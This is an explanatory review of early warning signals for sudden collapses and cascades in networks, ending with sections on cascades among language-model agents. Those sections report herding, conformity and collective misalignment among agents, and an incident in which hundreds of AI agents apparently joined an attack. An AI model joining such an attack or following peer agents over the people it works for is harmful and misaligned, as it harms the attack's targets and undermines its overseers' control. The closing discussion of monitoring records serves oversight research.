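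The factor in square brackets is the probability that a new seed was still inactive. It is needed because turning an active node into a seed changes nothing. The rest is the average avalanche size, counting the seed, and it grows without limit as cm approaches 1.

Near the jump, amplification grows as 1/√(f_c − f), so its inverse square falls along a nearly straight line that reaches zero at the jump. Extending this line from earlier measurements gives a forecast of where the jump will occur. In the example, amplification is 1.51 at 8.7 per cent seeds and 2.33 at 11.4 per cent. A line through the inverse squares, 0.44 and 0.18, reaches zero at 13.4 per cent, slightly below the true value.

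The forecast assumes that a jump will occur. At a mean degree of 4.4 there is no jump, but amplification still rises from 2.9 at 16.0 per cent seeds to 6.4 at 18.2 per cent, so the forecast predicts one at 18.8 per cent. Amplification instead reaches a maximum of about 17 and then declines. The warning would still be of some use, because the active share climbs from 32 to 55 per cent as seeds increase from 18.2 to 20.2 per cent.

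An analyst who knows the links and thresholds can calculate amplification on a computer. Anyone else has to add real seeds, and their effects are permanent. Because avalanches vary widely in size, estimating the average with a standard error of 10 per cent takes about 400 random test seeds when 13.0 per cent of nodes are seeds and over 1,600 when 13.6 per cent are. In a network of a million nodes at 13.6 per cent, about 640 more seeds trigger the jump, so the test seeds would trigger it before the measurement was complete.

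Amplification has an advantage over comparing the number of seeds with a theoretical threshold, because the response of a particular network depends on its own threshold, which may differ noticeably from the average. In a network of 1,000 nodes with c = 5 and r = 3, for example, the jump comes at about 137 seeds, give or take 12.

### Observers inside the core

A signal for k-cores that requires no extra damage comes from Goltsev and Dorogovtsev (2026), in *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks*. It works as follows:

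1. Choose a small fraction h of all nodes at random as observers. They are ordinary nodes and can disappear like any others.
2. Prune the damaged network to its k-core.
3. Keep only the observers that are marginal, with exactly k neighbours in the core.
4. From each of these, follow links from one marginal node to the next, and record every marginal node within reach.
5. Count the recorded nodes, each only once, and divide by the number of nodes in the core.
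6. Repeat with more observers, and divide the increase in this share by the increase in h.

The result is the susceptibility. When there are few observers, two of them rarely share a cluster, so each additional marginal observer adds its whole cluster to the count. The susceptibility then equals the average size of the marginal cluster around a random core node, where a node that is not marginal counts as zero.

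The growth of the susceptibility follows from the s^(−3/2) law for marginal clusters. Each node in a cluster of size s contributes s to the average, so the susceptibility is a sum of terms proportional to s^(−1/2) up to the cut-off s*, and this sum grows as √s*. The cut-off grows as 1/(p − p_c), where p is the surviving fraction of nodes and p_c is its critical value, so the susceptibility grows as 1/√(p − p_c).

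For the 3-core of an Erdős–Rényi network with mean degree 5, the susceptibility is 0.25 without damage and 0.7 when 80 per cent of the nodes survive. It reaches 2.4 at 70 per cent, 4.8 at 68 per cent and 19 at 67.1 per cent, just before the collapse at 67.02 per cent. Most of the increase therefore occurs within a few percentage points of the collapse.

With too few observers, the result depends on chance, so Goltsev and Dorogovtsev recommend averaging over several random selections. Using too many makes observers share clusters and lowers the peak. At the jump, the susceptibility is proportional to 1/√h, so a hundred times as many observers reduce the peak to a tenth.

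The signal can warn that a k-core is about to collapse but not that one is about to appear, because a network without a k-core has no core nodes to observe. Calculations for networks with dependency links, in which losing one node removes its partner, show a weaker form of this asymmetry. When the giant component is about to appear in a jump, the susceptibility levels off at a finite value, which is smaller for larger jumps. At a continuous transition, the susceptibility grows without limit on both sides, in inverse proportion to the distance from the transition.

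Goltsev and Dorogovtsev support the method by deriving and solving equations for random networks, not with data from real collapses. Lee and colleagues simulated pruning and found that avalanches grew at nearly the predicted rate, which is indirect evidence for the method. Using it in practice requires the correct value of k and a map of the network good enough to find the k-core.

### Nodes that change first

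The total active share can hide early losses among a few vulnerable nodes. Loppini, Filippi and Stanley (2019), in *Critical transitions in heterogeneous networks*, study a model in which nodes fail and recover. Every node can fail for internal reasons, and it can also fail at an additional rate while at least half of its neighbours are down. If F is the failed share among nodes with d neighbours, its equilibrium value is

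F = (1 + aR)/(b + 1 + aR)

Here R is the probability that at least half of the d neighbours have failed, and a and b are the rates of external failure and recovery, both relative to the rate of internal failure.

Suppose that a tenth of all neighbours have failed, with a = 100 and b = 10. For a node with two neighbours, one failed neighbour is enough, so R is 19 per cent and F is 67 per cent. A node with ten neighbours needs five failed neighbours, so R is only 0.16 per cent and F is about 10 per cent. Loppini and colleagues find this severe loss of low-degree nodes before the jump on a random network with mean degree 10, and they propose it as a warning signal. The loss hardly affects the total, because only about 7 per cent of the network's nodes have five or fewer neighbours.

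The signal can give false alarms because, according to the formula, low-degree nodes fail at a higher rate whenever some neighbours have failed, whether or not a jump follows. A useful alarm would have to show that the gap in failure rates between low-degree and high-degree nodes is growing faster than usual. The signal also depends on the threshold rule. If all nodes have the same activation threshold, hubs switch first, and an observer who watches only low-degree nodes would miss the early activity.

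In simulations of a different model, the best nodes to watch also depended on the direction of change. MacLaren, Kundu and Masuda (2023), in *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks*, studied networks in which each node has a low and a high state and nodes switch in several stages. The nodes that receive the most input from their neighbours tend to switch first when nodes start low, while those that receive the least tend to switch first when nodes start high. Five well-chosen nodes could give a signal at least as good as the whole network's, but the best set changed as the transition progressed.

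For ecosystems, the k-core itself can serve as a measure of safety. Morone, Del Ferraro and Makse (2018), in *The k-core as a predictor of structural collapse in mutualistic ecosystems*, model species that benefit one another, such as plants and pollinators. The benefit from a partner rises with the partner's abundance and then levels off. To solve the model, they replace this gradual response with an on–off switch. A species then supports its partners only if it has enough supporting partners itself, which is the pruning rule. The required number K is

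K = αs(γ + δ)/(γ − δ)²

where γ is the strength of the interactions, δ the death rate, s the strength of competition within a species, and α the abundance at which benefits reach half their maximum. The ecosystem collapses when K exceeds the largest k for which the network has a k-core.

In a plant–pollinator network from the Chilean Andes, this largest k is 4, and the simplified model collapses at K = 4. Numerical solutions with the gradual response also collapse near K = 4 for realistic death rates. As interactions weaken, species disappear in steps at whole-number values of K, starting with the outer layers of the network and ending with the innermost core. If death rates are low, K is roughly proportional to 1/γ, so an ecosystem with K = 2 and a 4-core could lose about half its interaction strength before collapsing.

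Morone and colleagues also placed real networks of plants, pollinators and seed-dispersing animals on a diagram of K against the highest core. All of them lay on the stable side, as the theory predicts for existing ecosystems. The comparison does not show whether the method can warn of a collapse, because none of these ecosystems collapsed. Applying the method elsewhere also requires estimates of interaction strengths, which are harder to obtain than a list of which species interact.

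### Signals in a time series

Other signals require neither a map nor thresholds, only a system that recovers from small disturbances. Let x be the deviation from the normal state, and suppose that each time step leaves a fraction a of it and adds a random disturbance:

x(t + 1) = a x(t) + noise

The correlation between successive values, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals a. The variance of x is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − a². As recovery slows, a approaches 1 and both quantities rise. If a increases from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples even though the disturbances are no larger. This slowing of recovery, called critical slowing down, occurs near many transitions because the force that restores the normal state weakens.

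In the basic models of threshold contagion, active nodes never recover, so there is no return to a normal state to measure. The closest equivalent is how long an avalanche lasts. With c = 5 and r = 3, the average number of new activations halves about every 3 rounds when 13.0 per cent of nodes are seeds, and about every 12 rounds when 13.6 per cent are. Ordinary time-series signals apply to systems with recovery, such as the model of Loppini and colleagues or a population whose members can rejoin after leaving.

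Even where slowing down occurs, detecting it takes many observations. MacLaren, Aihara and Masuda (2025), in *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics*, suggest at least 50 samples under each set of conditions. Fifty independent samples estimate the variance with a standard error of about 20 per cent. Near a transition, however, successive samples are correlated, and when that correlation is a = 0.9, 50 samples estimate the variance only as precisely as five independent ones. The estimate is therefore least reliable near the transition, where the signal should be strongest. Sampling for longer helps only if conditions stay the same throughout.

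Yu, MacLaren and Masuda (2025), in *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals for network dynamics*, found that the variances of individual nodes are a better signal than the covariances between them, even though avalanches link the nodes together. This held in calculations for four-node networks and in larger simulations. Sampling error may explain the result. By their formula, with 100 independent samples, the standard error of a variance is 14 per cent of its value, compared with 51 per cent for the covariance of two nodes with a correlation of 0.2.

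A high autocorrelation also does not show how far away a collapse is. *Human Values Matter* (2026) measures the autocorrelation of deviations in population size in simulated communities of language-model agents. It interprets a lag-1 value of 0.985 in one condition as a sign that this condition is closer to a tipping point than another with a value of 0.958. In the simple equation above, a disturbance takes about 46 time steps to shrink by half at 0.985 and about 16 at 0.958. The higher value is evidence of slower recovery, but many systems recover slowly without being about to collapse.

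### Signals in a single snapshot

Measuring many nodes once can replace measuring one node many times. The simplest signal from such a snapshot is the variance between nodes, which should rise as disturbances last longer. MacLaren, Aihara and Masuda compared six snapshot signals on 35 networks and a square lattice. The best signal depended on the model and on what was changing, although the asymmetry of the distribution and the standard deviation divided by the mean tended to do best. The signals behaved very differently on the lattice and were generally less reliable there.

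Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, identify a reason for such failures. Nodes with many neighbours have different normal states from nodes with few, and the difference can be larger than the fluctuations. When the influence between neighbours weakens, the normal states move closer together, so the variance between nodes can fall as the network approaches collapse.

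Their remedy is to record each node's state while the network is far from the transition, subtract this baseline from later measurements, and calculate the variance of the differences. They tested it in ten scenarios on 40 networks, counting a success when the signal rose significantly more steeply before the transition. The corrected variance succeeded on at least 85 per cent of the networks in eight scenarios, and on 60 per cent in the worst scenario. When the influence between neighbours weakened, the uncorrected variance succeeded on at most 20 per cent of the networks. The corrected signal also performed well when up to 80 per cent of the nodes were missing from the data.

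These results come from simulations of nodes whose states vary continuously, including models of epidemics and gene activity. The simulations did not cover threshold contagion with permanent changes. Each series ran up to a transition, so the success rates measure how often the method detects an approaching transition, not how often it gives false alarms in a stable network. An observer who starts measuring late also has no baseline from when the network was still far from a transition.

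### Jumps that start from a nucleus

Amplification and the observer method average over random places in the network. This works on a random network because marginal clusters grow everywhere, and the jump comes when they are about to form a giant cluster. But in the metastable phase of a spatial network, activation spreads only from a group above a critical size, so the averages can stay low until such a group appears.

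In the earlier example of a spatial network, each node has ten neighbours, r = 6 and 20 per cent of nodes are active. If one more node activates, each of its neighbours is inactive with probability 0.8, and has exactly five active nodes among its other nine neighbours with probability 1.65 per cent. One activation therefore directly causes only about 0.13 others on average. This low number makes the network seem far from any jump, even though 63 per cent of the nodes at the edge of a very large active circle have enough active neighbours to switch.

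*Nucleation phenomena and extreme vulnerability of spatial k-core systems* (Xue, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar phase in pruning, in which damage to one small area can spread until the whole network collapses. The area needed does not grow with the size of the network. The same amount of damage, scattered at random over a large network, would leave most neighbourhoods untouched.

Nucleation can therefore explain why Zhang and colleagues see no reliable warning before a spatial network becomes vulnerable, while Goltsev and Dorogovtsev derive one for random networks. A spatial network becomes vulnerable once a large enough active circle can expand. Small disturbances far from any such circle behave almost the same on both sides of that boundary, so their size and duration need not change there. The observer signal concerns a different boundary, where the whole network becomes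 unstable to small disturbances.

A test with larger disturbances is still possible. If the links and thresholds are known, a simulation can activate circles of increasing radius and find the smallest one that spreads. Its size directly measures vulnerability to a local group. A time series of ordinary fluctuations can provide this measure only if one of the fluctuations happens to be large enough.

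Some lattices may be an intermediate case. In Rizzo's avoided transition, fluctuations at first grow as they would before a hybrid transition, but the jump comes before they diverge. Extrapolating their growth to the point of divergence, as the amplification forecast does, would then predict the jump too late.

### A test on ten beehives

Honey bee colonies infested with the mite *Varroa destructor* can collapse within one or two years. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested time-series warning signals on data from a controlled study in northern Italy in 2018. Five hives were heavily infested and eventually collapsed. Another five were treated and stayed nearly free of mites. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes.

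The researchers calculated each indicator using only the data available up to that time, as a beekeeper would have to. They measured how consistently it rose or fell and how well this trend separated collapsing cases from healthy ones. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen collapsing case shows a stronger warning trend than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

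| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Only the falling mean did better than chance in both data sets, and even this result is weak. If each hive counts as one case, random variation with five hives per group gives a standard deviation of about 0.19 around 0.5, so 0.66 could easily be luck. The low value of 0.32 for variance could easily be luck too, so it does not show that rising variance is a sign of health.

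Proverbio and colleagues also worked out when an alarm based on the falling mean would have sounded, requiring the trend to stay above a threshold for at least five days. With daily averages, the alarm sounded in three of the five infested hives and all five healthy ones, and the earliest alarm, on 11 September, came from a healthy hive. With the more frequent readings, it sounded in all ten hives. The researchers had chosen the thresholds using these same hives, which should have made the results look better than they would elsewhere. Because the alarm sounded in every healthy hive, beekeepers could not use it to decide which hives to treat, though the researchers suggest that an imperfect warning a month ahead could still help.

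Several things could explain the failure. The hives cool in autumn whether or not they are healthy, and their temperature often did not follow the strength of the colony. The fluctuations were also strongly correlated over time from the start, so the correlation had little room to increase. In simulations of a colony model, no lasting, statistically significant signal appeared within a year at any sampling rate. With 10,000 days of data, such a signal took about 1,600 days to appear, and an infested colony can collapse sooner than that.

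The test also provides little evidence about jumps, because the population in the colony models shrinks continuously to zero as the death rate of foraging bees rises. The average is then a natural warning sign, and variance and autocorrelation need not behave as they do before a jump. In their study of multistage transitions, MacLaren and colleagues mention more encouraging cases from other fields, including the prediction of electrical grid failures and the reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom.

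### The decline of Friendster

Online communities come closer to threshold models because people may leave when their friends do. Garcia, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2013), in *Social Resilience in Online Communities*, assume that each user compares a fixed cost of staying with a benefit from every remaining friend. If the cost equals the benefit from three friends, a user needs at least four to stay, and the 4-core remains once departures stop. A worse interface or a more attractive competitor raises the ratio of cost to benefit, and therefore k.

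They applied the model to Friendster, an early social network that lost most of its users to competitors and closed in 2011. Shortly before it closed, the Internet Archive copied its public data, which covered 117 million users and 2.58 billion links. They compared Friendster with two successful communities, Livejournal and Facebook, and two in decline, Orkut and Myspace. The distributions of k-cores differed between communities, so the same rise in the cost-to-benefit ratio would drive out different shares of their users.

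Garcia and colleagues identified periods in which new Friendster users faced an unfavourable ratio, and they describe this as a precursor of the collapse. But they found it after the collapse, in the only one of the five communities that had failed, so the study gives no rate of missed collapses or false alarms. A proper test would fix the alarm threshold in advance and apply it to many communities, including ones that survive.

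Incomplete data also limit the comparison. Friendster users could delete their data before the archive copied the site, and the Orkut sample covers only about 11 per cent of that community. Missing users make the remaining users appear to have fewer friends, so the k-cores look smaller than they are. The model's main assumption may also fail. Garcia and colleagues cite another online community in which 65 per cent of the users with no friends were still active after three months. In a community like that, a shrinking k-core need not lead to departures.

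### Missed warnings

All the signals that measure a network's response depend on conditions changing slowly enough for the network to settle. Suppose that, in the network with c = 5 and r = 3, the share of seeds rises from 13.0 per cent by a tenth of a percentage point per round. When it passes the critical 13.66 per cent, only about 22 per cent of the nodes are active, compared with 26 per cent under slow seeding, and each round adds about four active nodes per new seed. An observer would conclude that the network is still well short of its jump, although activation is already certain to spread through most of it.

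After the network passes the threshold, the long plateau can mislead an observer again because little changes in each round. A time series that includes both the approach and the plateau mixes a period when the network can still remain stable with one when it will collapse unless someone intervenes. Sudden shocks give even less warning. Proverbio and colleagues note that theory does not predict slowing down before transitions caused by a sudden shock, a large random disturbance, or conditions that change too fast for the system to follow.

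Signals based on random seeds also understate the risk from deliberate attempts to cause a jump. When 13.0 per cent of nodes are seeds, seeding a random inactive node activates about four others on average. By a rough estimate, the largest marginal cluster in a network of a million nodes then contains more than a hundred nodes, and someone who knows the links can activate all of them with one seed. Far fewer well-chosen seeds than random ones can be enough to trigger a jump, so low average amplification offers little protection against such a person. The local damage studied by Xue and colleagues is more worrying because it only has to be concentrated in one place and doesn't require a search for special nodes.

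The number of neighbours a node needs, k, is often unknown, and an error of one can hide the danger. In an Erdős–Rényi network with mean degree 5.2, the 3-core survives until random damage has removed about 36 per cent of the nodes, and its susceptibility is 0.2. If nodes need four neighbours rather than three, the relevant core is the 4-core, which has a susceptibility of 2.9 and collapses after the loss of 1 per cent of the nodes. A careful analyst would calculate the susceptibility for several values of k, but would then have to decide which of the conflicting results to act on.

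### False alarms

Variance and autocorrelation can rise for reasons unrelated to a system's own stability. Disturbances may become larger or last longer, as when a dry spell continues for weeks instead of days. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) describes simulations of two coupled systems in which the first passes its fluctuations to the second, whose variance and autocorrelation then rise even though it is far from its own threshold. Measuring the disturbances as well as the response would help to distinguish these effects from a loss of stability, but a single time series does not allow this.

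A better way to measure recovery is to disturb the system slightly and observe how quickly it returns. This avoids confusing larger disturbances with slower recovery, but it requires permission to interfere and a disturbance small enough to be safe. In threshold contagion where changes are permanent, every test also brings the network closer to its jump.

Even an accurate signal produces mostly false alarms if jumps are rare. Suppose it detects 90 per cent of approaching jumps and sounds in only 10 per cent of periods that do not end in a jump. If 1 per cent of all periods end in a jump, about 8 per cent of the alarms are correct. Requiring a stronger signal reduces false alarms, but near a hybrid transition it also delays the correct ones. Amplification and susceptibility grow as the inverse square root of the distance to the transition, so an alarm set at twice the level sounds only when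 a quarter of the original alarm's distance remains.

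## What can be carried over to populations of AI agents

Many warning signals are hard to use because nobody knows the thresholds. When a language model makes an agent's decisions, a researcher can measure the agent's threshold by presenting the same situation hundreds of times and changing only the number of peers who have already acted. The researcher can then use the measured thresholds to predict cascades among simple agents on a known network. Agents that share a message board, remember earlier exchanges or reverse their decisions fit the theory less well.

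### Measuring a threshold by asking repeatedly

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulate agents that decide whether to share a political post. Each agent follows d others, and its prompt includes the number m of them who support the post. Mistral 7B, a small open language model, then answers yes or no. For each combination of m and d, Baumann and Starnini run the prompt 200 times and use the share of yes answers as the sharing probability q(m, d).

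Agents with more contacts needed more of them to share first, but this number grew more slowly than the number of contacts. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely to answer yes than no once six or seven had shared. For an agent with 152 contacts, it took between 12 and 18. The agents therefore followed neither a uniform threshold r nor a fixed fraction of contacts.

The probability q does not give the threshold directly, because an agent that declines gets another chance whenever one more contact shares. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

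R(m | d) = 1 − [1 − q(1, d)] · [1 − q(2, d)] · … · [1 − q(m, d)]

This is the threshold distribution R from the activation equation for random networks. For example, if the probability q that an agent shares is 10 per cent at every exposure, 52 per cent of agents have shared after seven exposures. Taking the threshold as the point where q exceeds one half would therefore overestimate it.

Baumann and Starnini put R into the equation and compared the results with simulated populations of 1,000 agents that queried the model at every decision. On Erdős–Rényi networks with mean degree 5, the size of the cascade jumped as the share of seeds rose, reaching half the agents once seeds made up 6 to 21 per cent of the population, depending on the post. With mean degree 2, it grew smoothly for all but one of the four posts. The exception was a post about gun rights, which agents shared in 82 per cent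 of trials when one of their three contacts had shared it, compared with at most 23 per cent for the other posts. The equation predicted these differences well, though two posts spread slightly earlier than expected.

As Baumann and Starnini point out, this agreement is unsurprising, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers. It shows that the measurement captured everything relevant in this set-up, but it is weak evidence about agents that see more. The errors from simpler measurements are more informative. On networks with hubs, averaging the response over all degrees predicted a large cascade from almost no seeds, whereas in the simulations 6 to 15 per cent of agents had to be seeds. Agents with ten or more contacts made up 11 per cent of these networks but had 94 per cent of the weight in the average. A response measured in one large group also gave poor predictions,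 so testing an agent against a crowd does not show how it will act among a few contacts.

The theory of the hybrid transition should apply to these jumps, since both links and thresholds are known here. Baumann and Starnini show mathematically that amplification grows without limit as the system approaches the tipping point, but they did not measure avalanches. This growth also magnifies errors in the measured response, so predictions are least reliable near the jump.

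### Thresholds depend on the situation

*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) avoids repeated trials by calculating the probability that an agent accepts a claim from the scores the model assigns to its two possible answers. The agents, which run on the small model Qwen2.5-3B, are told how many of ten peers accept a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston. They accepted a plausible claim after three endorsements if the peers were experts, but needed about nine if the peers were unreliable. Agents instructed to be credulous accepted even implausible claims after one endorsement, while agents instructed to be highly sceptical never accepted any. A threshold therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, instructions and claim, and changing the instructions can change it completely.

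In networks of 30 such agents, claims of intermediate plausibility sometimes spread widely and sometimes hardly at all under identical conditions. Such variation is expected near a jump, but 30 agents are too few to distinguish a jump from a steep rise. Claims also spread further when neighbours had many neighbours in common, reaching 67 per cent of agents on average, compared with 43 per cent on more random networks. The tree equations leave out this effect. The simulations also converted the fraction of endorsing neighbours into a number out of ten, which assumes that only the fraction matters. Baumann and Starnini found that this assumption is wrong for Mistral 7B.

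Some agents may not need several peers to influence them. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports average conformity of 80 to 88 per cent across eight models, with no consistent difference between a casual mention by a few people and an executive order. In a small test with grok-4.3, *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) found that a third of a seed's neighbours adopted its answer, whether the seed had two, four or five neighbours. If one contact is often enough to change an agent's answer, spreading resembles ordinary percolation and need not be abrupt. However, neither result shows how an agent's response changes as more peers agree.

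### How large a committed minority must be

Other experiments measure how many agents it takes to overturn an established convention. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24 and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name. Each agent saw only its last five interactions, yet every population settled on a single name. They then added agents that always used a rival name. The whole population switched when the number of these committed agents exceeded a critical value, and the two names coexisted when it was lower. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, report that the critical share in that work ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in an experiment with people.

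*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) finds that the critical share settles at a fixed value as the population grows, so it is not just an effect of small groups. The value can depend strongly on the direction of change. In populations running a DeepSeek model, 3 per cent of agents were enough to replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63 per cent.

Passaro and colleagues extended these measurements to networks of 10,000 agents, using recorded response probabilities from four models instead of live queries. On a network with strong hubs, the median critical share was 3 per cent when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16 per cent when they were placed at random and 35 per cent when they had the fewest links. Results from populations in which any two agents can meet did not carry over reliably to networks with fixed partners. For the model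 Phi-4, the median share needed to overturn the preferred word was 29 per cent when any two agents could meet and 13 per cent when each agent had four fixed partners. For Llama 3.1, the share rose from 24 to 31 per cent.

These experiments show tipping points, but the seed equation does not predict where they lie, because ordinary agents in the naming game can switch back and they meet one partner at a time without seeing how many neighbours have switched. Hubs matter because they take part in more interactions rather than because they reach a threshold sooner.

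### When everyone reads one channel

On a message board that every agent reads, each agent is in effect a neighbour of all the others. The network is no longer sparse, and a map of links adds nothing. If changes are permanent and H(S) is the share of agents that act once a share S of the population is active, the outcome is the smallest solution of

S = f + (1 − f) H(S)

The jump carries over, because the smallest solution can still disappear when the curve stops touching the diagonal. If H is smooth, the square-root law, the growing amplification and the long plateau also carry over. Results that depend on an agent's position do not carry over, including the role of hubs, local clusters of marginal nodes and growth from a nucleus.

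Running every agent on the same model can also weaken the warning. On a random network, agents with identical thresholds still differ in how many active neighbours they have, so some activate early. On a shared board they all see the same number, and the only remaining variation is in the agents' own responses. Suppose that thresholds follow a bell curve around 30 per cent of the population:

| Standard deviation of thresholds | Seeds at the jump | Active just before the jump | Amplification 0.6 points before the jump |
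|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 9.0% | 13.9% | 2.5 |
| 2 percentage points | 24.6% | 25.3% | 1.25 |

The more uniform population needs more seeds, but it shows almost no additional activity before nearly everyone acts. This follows from the equation, but no experiment with agents has tested it yet. Random variation in a model's answers, different instructions, or a mixture of models would spread the thresholds out.

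*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment with a shared signal. It used 13 models and 168,480 agents, each of which chose four of 48 new songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In most populations, agents could see how many recommendations each song had already received. For each model and type of display, eight populations of 720 agents started from identical conditions, but their favourites diverged. When the display ranked songs by recommendations, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models. In a similar experiment with people, popularity moved closer to independent judgement over time in 15 of 16 groups, but the agent populations showed no consistent correction.

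These results show that early actions on a shared channel can have lasting effects. They do not show a threshold jump, because each agent acted only once and the songs competed for a limited number of choices. The comparison with people is also inexact, since the human participants listened to music instead of reading lyrics.

The length of the channel may matter too. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) tested models available that year and found that the tendency to follow a majority usually weakened as groups grew. Groups running Llama 3 70B had difficulty agreeing above about 30 members, and groups running GPT-4 Turbo above about 1,000. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that this limit reflects how well a model detects a weak majority in a long list, and is not a true phase transition. Agents could therefore behave differently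 when a board shows a running total than when it lists every message.

### Reversals and restarts

The mapping between spreading and pruning requires changes to be permanent. Sharing a post or sending a message may meet this requirement, but holding an opinion does not. Even if agents can change their minds, the population may not recover after the original pressure ends. Banerjee and Moghaddas separately measured how likely agents were to keep a belief they already held. They then raised the share of permanent believers until the claim spread. When they reduced that share back to zero, the rest of the population still believed the claim.

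De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found the same persistence in groups of 50 agents that could see one another's opinions. For one pair of opinions, adding 35 agents with a fixed view changed the majority, and the change lasted after they left. For another pair, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. The difference depended on the strength of conformity, β, and the model's own bias, h. If m is the share holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, m settles at a solution of

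m = tanh[β(m + h)]

When β is 2, a majority opposed to the bias can persist if the magnitude of h is below about 0.27. At that limit the curve again touches the diagonal, and the opposing majority disappears abruptly. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the measured values of β and h predicted the tipping points well.

In Baumann and Starnini's simulations, an agent reconsidered only when another contact had shared, but an AI agent that rereads an unchanged board gets a new chance to act each time. If that chance is 1 per cent and the readings are independent, about 63 per cent of such agents will have acted after 100 readings. The outcome then depends on how often agents check the board as well as on how many peers have acted.

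Restarting an agent may clear its memory but leave the messages on the board. The restarted agent then sees the same number of active peers as before and may act again. To return the population to its earlier state, an operator would probably have to remove the messages as well as restart the agents.

### The records that monitoring would require

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which AI agents joined an attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, puts the number at about 700 of some 1,200 agents. We cannot tell from these totals whether the agents crossed a threshold together or acted independently for similar reasons, so we cannot call the event a hybrid transition on this evidence.

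To tell these possibilities apart, an operator would need to know which agent read which message, and when. A list of posts is not enough, because a message affects only the agents that read it. The operator would also need to know how many peers each agent knew had acted each time it decided whether to act. These records need to include decisions not to act, because data on only the agents that acted would overrepresent those with low thresholds.

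The third is an estimate of how many agents are one exposure from acting. If agents respond probabilistically, each inactive agent counts as a fraction of a marginal node, equal to the probability that one more active peer will make it act. For each agent that has just acted, the operator can add up these probabilities over that agent's inactive readers. The average of these sums is the branching ratio B, which shows how close the population is to a jump.

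On a widely read board, even very small probabilities of acting matter. If a message reaches 1,000 inactive agents and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of acting and posting in turn, B is 1. If a test of 200 replays produced no actions, the true probability could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, which would give a B of 15. Measuring a probability of 0.1 per cent with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 replays.

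Replaying can also distinguish influence between agents from similarity. If an agent often acts when the replay shows it no active peers, it is effectively a seed, and a group of such agents may act together without influencing one another. Baumann and Starnini showed that replays with different numbers of peers can measure the thresholds of simple agents. The method may extend to working agents, but this is an inference from their results. The operator would have to save the model version, instructions, sampling settings and everything the agent had seen, and run the replays without access to live systems.

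Agents with memory are harder to test. Baumann and Starnini note that their formula for R fails if an agent's earlier decisions affect later ones. A replay would then have to repeat the whole sequence of exposures with the actual messages, because agents may respond to the arguments as well as to the number of peers. Such tests would also need many queries. Even for agents without memory, measuring the response at up to 155 contacts took about two million queries per post.
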